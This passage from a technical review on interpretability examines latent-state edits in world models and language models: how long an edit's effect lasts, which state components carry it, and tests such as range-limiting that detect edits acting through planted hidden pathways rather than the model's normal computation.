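The two studies' results may differ because of the models' designs. Berger and colleagues suspect that the attractor results from the VAE-style training of RSSMs, which DINO-WM doesn't use. But the studies also used different tasks, ensembles and measures of error. A researcher can check for an attractor by starting rollouts from the mismatched control states and plotting disagreement against the real error at each step.

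### How long an edit's effect lasts

Yao and colleagues measured whether a correction to a latent state still helps after the editing stops. They used the world models DreamerV3, DIAMOND and STORM. DIAMOND generates each frame with a diffusion model that takes the previous four frames as input. STORM combines a discrete code with a transformer that keeps a history of earlier steps.

Each model made four predictions without an edit, received one edit while making the next prediction, and then ran for eight more steps with no further edits. The edited and unedited rollouts used the same actions and noise. The ten editing methods ranged from adding the average correction in the training data to training a small network to infer the right correction.

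The table gives the improvement over the unedited rollout in percentage points. Each task has its own measure of accuracy, so the numbers are comparable only within a task.

| World model and task | Reference patch, edited step | Reference patch, eight steps later | Reference patch, average of the eight steps | Best of ten methods, average of the eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 8.02 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
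| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 12.71 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 1.47 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 0.74 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 1.97 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.09 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 2.65 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The reference patch always helped later predictions, but its benefit shrank between the edited step and the eighth step in six of the nine combinations. Even a correction based on a real observation can fade, so fading alone is weak evidence that an edit was unrealistic.

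The other methods were inconsistent. The last column makes them look better than they were because it shows the best result, chosen after the fact. Many of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Of the 90 combinations of method, model and task, 68 did worse on the test data than on the validation data, and 25 went from helping to harming. The methods had only 8 to 18 training episodes or levels per task, so more data might improve them.

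To find out why a method failed, Yao and colleagues rescaled the reference patch to the size of the method's edit. With DIAMOND on Crafter, a trained editor called LoReFT improved later predictions by 0.18 points. The reference patch improved them by 10.76 at full size but only 0.48 at LoReFT's size, so LoReFT's edits were mostly too small. With STORM on Crafter, LoReFT made predictions worse by 1.07 points, while a reference patch of the same size improved them by 3.43, so LoReFT's edits were in the wrong direction. The difference matters for realism checks because an edit that is too small to do anything will usually pass them.

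One CoinRun level shows why an edited rollout should be compared with the unedited one. STORM's prediction of the terrain was 72.2% accurate before the reference patch and 96.4% accurate with it. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, lower than before the patch. The patch was still helping, though, because the unedited rollout had fallen to 61.3% by then, 8.7 points lower. Yao and colleagues chose this level because the repair and the decline were easy to see, and its gains were much larger than STORM's average on CoinRun.

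### Which part of the state carries the effect

Yao and colleagues also traced how an edit affects later steps. One step after the edit, they reset part of the state to its value in the unedited rollout and measured how much improvement remained over steps 9 to 24. These examples are for the reference patch, in percentage points.

| World model and task | Nothing reset | Newest frame or code reset | Older frames or memory reset |
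|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 5.43 | 0.01 | 5.40 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

In DIAMOND, the newest generated frame carries nearly all of the effect, while in DreamerV3 the memory h carries it. STORM uses both its current code and its transformer history.

Resetting one part creates another mismatched state, which could disrupt the rollout by itself. As a control, Yao and colleagues repeated the procedure after random edits of equal size. In DreamerV3 on Cartpole, resetting the memory caused a loss of 1.10 points after a reference patch but only 0.15 after a random edit, so the mismatch doesn't explain most of the loss. They ran this control for only three of the nine combinations, and the difference was clear in five of the twelve comparisons.

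A researcher should score the part of the state that carries the edit's effect. After an edit to z in an RSSM, the score −log p(z | h) can return to normal one step later because the model samples the next code z from the new memory h. The edit may still be present in h, but this score is conditioned on h and doesn't test whether h itself is realistic. A separate score can test this by measuring the distance between h and natural memories at the same step.

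### Repeating the edit

If an edit's effect fades, the researcher can reapply the edit at every step. Alrasheed and colleagues tested this with MEND's corrections to DINO-WM's predictions. On Wall, correcting a single prediction reduced its error by 6.4%, but when they corrected only the first step of a rollout, the benefit disappeared immediately. Correcting every step reduced the error by 8.2% at step 1, 5.6% at step 5 and 3.5% at step 9.

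This is consistent with the lasting effects of Yao and colleagues' reference patches, because a reference patch replaces a whole component of the model with one computed from a real observation, while MEND removes only a small part of the error. The model also adds new errors at each step. Without correction, the average error on Wall rose from 1.77 to 2.83 between steps 1 and 9.

Another option is to train the editor to improve the four predictions after the edit instead of the edited prediction, as Yao and colleagues did with a version of LoReFT. Over steps 17 to 24, this version did better than the original in six of the nine combinations. The clearest improvement was with DIAMOND on Cartpole, where the average gain over eight steps rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points. But it gained the same 3.24 points when asked to change nothing, so it had probably learned a general correction. On CoinRun,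 it reduced DIAMOND's accuracy at the edited step by 8.67 points.

Setting an object's velocity to −1 once tests what the model predicts after a sudden change, while setting it to −1 at every step tests what it predicts when something keeps forcing the object to the left. With repeated edits, the velocity stays at −1 because the researcher keeps resetting it, so this doesn't show that the model would maintain it. Each edit can also create a new mismatch with the rest of the state, so researchers need to compute the scores after every edit and compare them with scores from natural rollouts at the same step.

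## Testing whether a familiar-looking edit acts through the model's normal computation

A researcher who edits a latent state usually wants to learn which computation the model normally uses to choose an action or predict the next state. Realism scores don't show whether an edit tests that computation fairly, because an edit with a good score can change the output through a different computation, and a fair test can have a very poor score.

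### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural states harmless to a claim if it doesn't affect later computation. Suppose the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and an edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the edit doesn't change the layer's output however large v is, even though a large v could produce a very high distance score.

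Part of a change can also have no effect on later layers. Suppose one entry is about 1 in slow scenes and 3 in fast ones, but later layers use only its sign. Putting a 3 into a slow scene creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output doesn't change because both values are positive.

A harmful departure from natural states activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that stays inactive in those states. The edit may then produce the expected answer through a computation the model doesn't normally use.

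Whether a departure is a problem depends on the claim. Adding v leaves Wh unchanged, but it changes the individual products of weights and activations that add up to Wh, so it could invalidate a claim about one of those products. A hidden pathway may be acceptable if a researcher claims only that an edit is sufficient to make a simulated car brake, but it would undermine the claim that the car normally brakes for the same reason.

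### A small network in which the wrong unit fires

Grant and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a network that takes four numbers (a, b, c, d). Three units compute the values below, and each outputs zero if its value is negative (this is the ReLU function):

- Unit 1: 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- Unit 2: b − 0.5
- Unit 3: a + b − c − d

The network classifies a state as A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and as B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

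| State | (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

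Both edits flip the answer, but the first does so entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural states. The second works through unit 1, which is also active for one of the natural A states. Judged by their answers alone, the two edits would seem equally successful.

One can move each edited state to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A states. Both edited states land on (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units output zero, so both answers go back to B. Grant and colleagues reasonably take this reversal to confirm that the effect came from leaving the natural states, but it doesn't show which edit used the silent unit. The point where both edits land is also the average of the two natural A states, and the network doesn't classify it as A.

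A hidden pathway can stay unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, that depends partly on a context value. The first B state normally produces C only if the context value is above 1.25, but the edit lowers that threshold to 0.75. An experiment that used only contexts below 0.75 would not reveal this side effect.

They therefore recommend reporting how far an edited state departs from natural states in directions that later layers use, and repeating the edit in different contexts. The language-model study *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) follows this advice by applying one intervention at five depths and on three prompt distributions. For a world model, the contexts could be different tracks, speeds and action sequences.

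### Planting hidden pathways in language models

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful edits worked for the wrong reason, so there are no known answers to score a detector against. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen address this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They did not test world models.

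The models had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, or between "he" and "she". Each planted unit responds to activity along one direction in a later layer, and fires only when that activity exceeds the highest value any benchmark prompt produces. The units therefore stay silent on those prompts and don't change the model's answers. An edit may still push the activity above the threshold.

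The planted units affect the answer in one of four ways:

- They write to the model's output directly.
- They drive one existing neuron.
- They drive 64 existing neurons.
- They drive 128 existing neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. The interventions included full patches, additions of mean differences and edits along trained directions. Liu and Chen then switched off the planted units and checked the answer again. If a successful edit's answer flipped back, the edit had worked through the wrong mechanism.

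Realism scores on the edited state were poor at finding these cases. Liu and Chen tested the distance to the nearest natural state and the local-PCA distance, which is the edited state's distance from a flat surface fitted through neighbouring natural states. Among successful edits on the gender task, both had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and type of pathway.

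An AUROC below 0.5 means the edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Reversing the score wouldn't reliably fix this, because on the verb task both distances performed close to chance in the two Pythia models.

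The distances looked better when Liu and Chen included the failed edits. With those included, the nearest-neighbour score had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.84 for finding edits whose effect came mostly from a planted pathway. But the advantage disappeared among the successful edits, which are the ones researchers draw conclusions from.

Distance scores also flagged harmless departures. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set each score's threshold to catch 90% of harmful edits. At those thresholds, nearest-neighbour distance flagged 95% of the harmless departures and Mahalanobis distance flagged more than 99%.

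### Limiting later units to their natural ranges

Liu and Chen's own test examines the computation after the edit:

1. Record the range of each later neuron in natural runs, separately for each answer. They use the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile.
2. Apply the edit. Note the answer and its margin M, which measures how strongly the model prefers it to the alternative.
3. Run the model again with the same edit, but force every later neuron into its natural range for that answer. Work layer by layer, so that later layers receive the limited values.
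4. Subtract the new margin from M and divide by the typical margin on natural prompts. Treat a negative result as zero.

Suppose the margin is 4 after the edit and 1 with the limits in place, and natural prompts typically have a margin of 3. The score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so activity outside the natural ranges added as much to the margin as a natural prompt typically has in total. A harmless departure scores zero because it doesn't change later activity.

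The test distinguishes the two edits in the small network. Unit 3 is always zero in natural A states, so limiting it to its natural range removes the first edit's entire effect. Unit 1 ranges from 0 to 0.25 in those states, so the second edit still produces the same answer when the limit is applied.

The next table gives the range of AUROCs for finding wrong-mechanism successes across the four models and two tasks. "Grant's test" takes the part of the edit that lies outside the local surface, adds it to other natural states and measures how much their outputs change.

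| Score | Single neurons leave their ranges | Only the combination is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant's test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Distance of later activity from natural activity | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Limiting each later neuron | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activity to a local natural surface, then limiting | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

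The first column makes the limiting test look better than it is, because Liu and Chen built those pathways to be visible in single neurons and treat them as a sanity check. Comparing the test with the distance of later activity is still useful, because unusual activity may not affect the answer, and limiting that activity measures whether the answer depended on it.

The second column shows the harder case. On the three larger models, limiting single neurons gave AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.70. First moving the activity to a local natural surface raised the AUROC to 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. On the gender task, the AUROC reached only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen.

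Another example from Grant and colleagues shows how this failure can happen. Suppose a network computes h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2, and h₁ and h₂ are equal in every natural state, so they cancel. The natural state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives −1.

That is exactly the second state's output, so the researcher might conclude that h₂ carries the answer, although h₃ and h₄ carry it in natural states. Limiting each entry to its natural range changes nothing, because every entry is already within that range. Such limits would also leave Edit B in the invented example unchanged.

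When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the AUROC of the limiting test fell from 0.86 to 0.76, so some of the exact figures may not replicate. Later layers can also compensate when the test limits earlier ones, so the lost margin is only an estimate of how much the answer depended on unnatural activity.

### Trained edits find the shortcuts

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction in the model's activations so that swapping values along it produces the intended answer. The training objective doesn't depend on how the model computes that answer. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task in models with visible planted pathways, between 81% and 100% of its successes got most of their margin from those pathways. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% for GPT-2 and up to 76% for Qwen.

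They also prevented DAS from using the directions that carried most of the genuine signal. It still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the gender examples, mostly through planted pathways. A trained edit's high success rate is therefore weak evidence about how the model normally works, particularly if the training never penalised unnatural activity.

This doesn't establish how common hidden pathways are in unmodified models. In those models, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard edits lost more than a typical margin under the limiting test. The exception was Qwen with the restricted form of DAS, where about 30% of the successes on the verb task lost that much when DAS excluded only one or four main directions. The successes that lost this much are candidates for inspection and have not been confirmed to use hidden pathways.

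The 0.8% figure is reassuring only about pathways that push single neurons outside their normal ranges. In the models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80% to 94% of the edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when single neurons left those ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unnatural.

### The closest tests on world models

No equivalent benchmark seems to exist for world models. The closest work is the follow-up to the collision study, in which Chen and Liu compare how a recurrent world model responds to further small changes after an edit. They compute a 64 × 192 matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of each entry of the latent state on the predicted positions and velocities over the next eight steps.

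They computed this matrix for the unedited state, the edited state and the state the model reaches by observing the altered velocity. The edit moved the most influential directions towards those of the state reached by observation. So the model's later predictions from these two states were similar, both in their values and in what they were sensitive to.

This is better evidence of a shared computation than a matching rollout. A hidden unit that the edit switched on could appear as an extra sensitive direction, though a saturated unit might not, because small changes no longer affect it. The method requires a reference patch. A shift towards the right directions can still leave a large gap.

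In the original collision study, a different Liu and Chen checked that velocity edits meant for the wrong object or the wrong time did not produce the intended future. Such controls can expose an edit that works by disturbing the model in general, but they can't rule out a hidden pathway, because it may respond as selectively as a normal one.

*Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) edited the memory h of a DreamerV3-style model with about 12 million parameters. A linear probe had found a direction that tracked whether the model had recently made a run of surprising errors. Aadithiyan removed the component along this direction or replaced it with the value from a real state, and compared the results with those of edits along 50 random directions.

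Both edits changed the probe's score more than any of the random ones did, but that isn't very informative, because removing the direction a probe uses naturally changes the probe's output. The edit didn't clearly change the error of the model's next prediction in any of five training runs. Aadithiyan therefore concludes that the direction isn't the mechanism behind the model's short-term accuracy. A better way to test an edit is to measure its effect on an action or a prediction that the probe didn't help to define.

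### A proposal for a dynamics model and policy

With a few changes, Liu and Chen's limiting test could be used on world models. The following procedure is a proposal, and its accuracy is unknown.

For a policy, the researcher first chooses a margin, such as the score for braking minus the score for accelerating, and then records the range of every hidden unit across natural states of the intended situation in which the agent brakes. The researcher then applies the edit, runs the policy with and without keeping each unit within its recorded range, and compares the margins.

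Suppose the margin is −2 before the edit and 3 after it. If the margin only drops to 2.6 with the limits in place, ordinary levels of activity are enough to explain the braking. If it falls to −1, the braking depended on activity that natural braking doesn't involve.

For a dynamics model, the margin could be the predicted change in one variable, such as how far a block moves at the next step. The researcher limits the hidden units that compute the next memory and code, but not the edited state, because limiting that could undo the edit. Outputs such as distance have no classes, so the natural runs used for comparison should have a similar predicted movement. If the edit comes partway through a rollout, the comparison should also use the same step of those runs.

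The researcher also needs to run natural states through the same procedure to set a conformal threshold for the lost margin. With thousands of units, a few will fall outside their recorded ranges even in a natural state. A reference patch is another useful comparison. If it loses as much of its margin as the edit does, the limits may be too tight, or the patched code may not fit the old memory.

A researcher can test whether the procedure works by planting a pathway in the policy. The researcher adds a unit that fires only when the value along some direction exceeds its natural maximum, and that raises the braking score when it fires. After confirming that the unit doesn't change the agent's actions in held-out episodes, the researcher looks for edits that trigger it and computes the AUROC of the limiting test.

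Unusual combinations of individually ordinary values may be a bigger problem here than in language models. The gates in an RSSM's memory always take values between 0 and 1, so if natural states already cover most of that range, an edit has little room to push a gate outside its natural values. It therefore makes sense to also run the version that moves activity to a local natural surface, and to plant some pathways that affect only combinations of values.

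### Keeping edits close to natural states

Some methods try to prevent harmful departures instead of detecting them. Grant and colleagues train DAS with an extra term, the counterfactual-latent loss, which pulls each edited state ĥ towards a target h*. The target is the average of natural states that already have the intended values:

Loss = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

The first part of the loss penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this loss brought the edited states closer to natural ones without reducing the success rate.

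Grant and colleagues also tested, on a synthetic task with ten classes, a version that applies the loss only along the directions DAS identified. The earth mover's distance between edited and natural states was 0.007 with this loss alone and 0.032 with ordinary DAS, and both methods succeeded more than 99% of the time. The new version also worked better when they transferred the learned directions to classes with different spacing.

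They describe the method as a first step because it reduces harmless departures along with harmful ones and doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. Pulling an edit all the way to an average of natural states can also cancel the intended effect. This would happen in the small network above, where the average of the natural A states isn't classified as A. In a world model, the state from a reference patch may be a safer target than an average.

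Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in later layers. On GPT-2's gender task with visible pathways, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied mostly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the genuine directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways, so the penalty can't create a normal route when none is available. They tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

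Another approach changes the path of the edit. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to natural activations and moves the edited state along it instead of in a straight line. In the earlier example of a robot's heading stored on a circle, the straight line from north to south passes through the centre, which represents no heading, while the curved path passes through east or west. Yao and colleagues adapted this idea to world models, but their version often failed to improve later predictions.

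*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on a language model's activations and uses it to move edited activations back towards natural ones. Researchers should check that the variable still has its intended value after this correction, which may undo the edit. Like the curved path, the correction controls only where the edited state lies. Liu and Chen found that edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural states than genuine successes, so a corrected edit's downstream effects still need testing.
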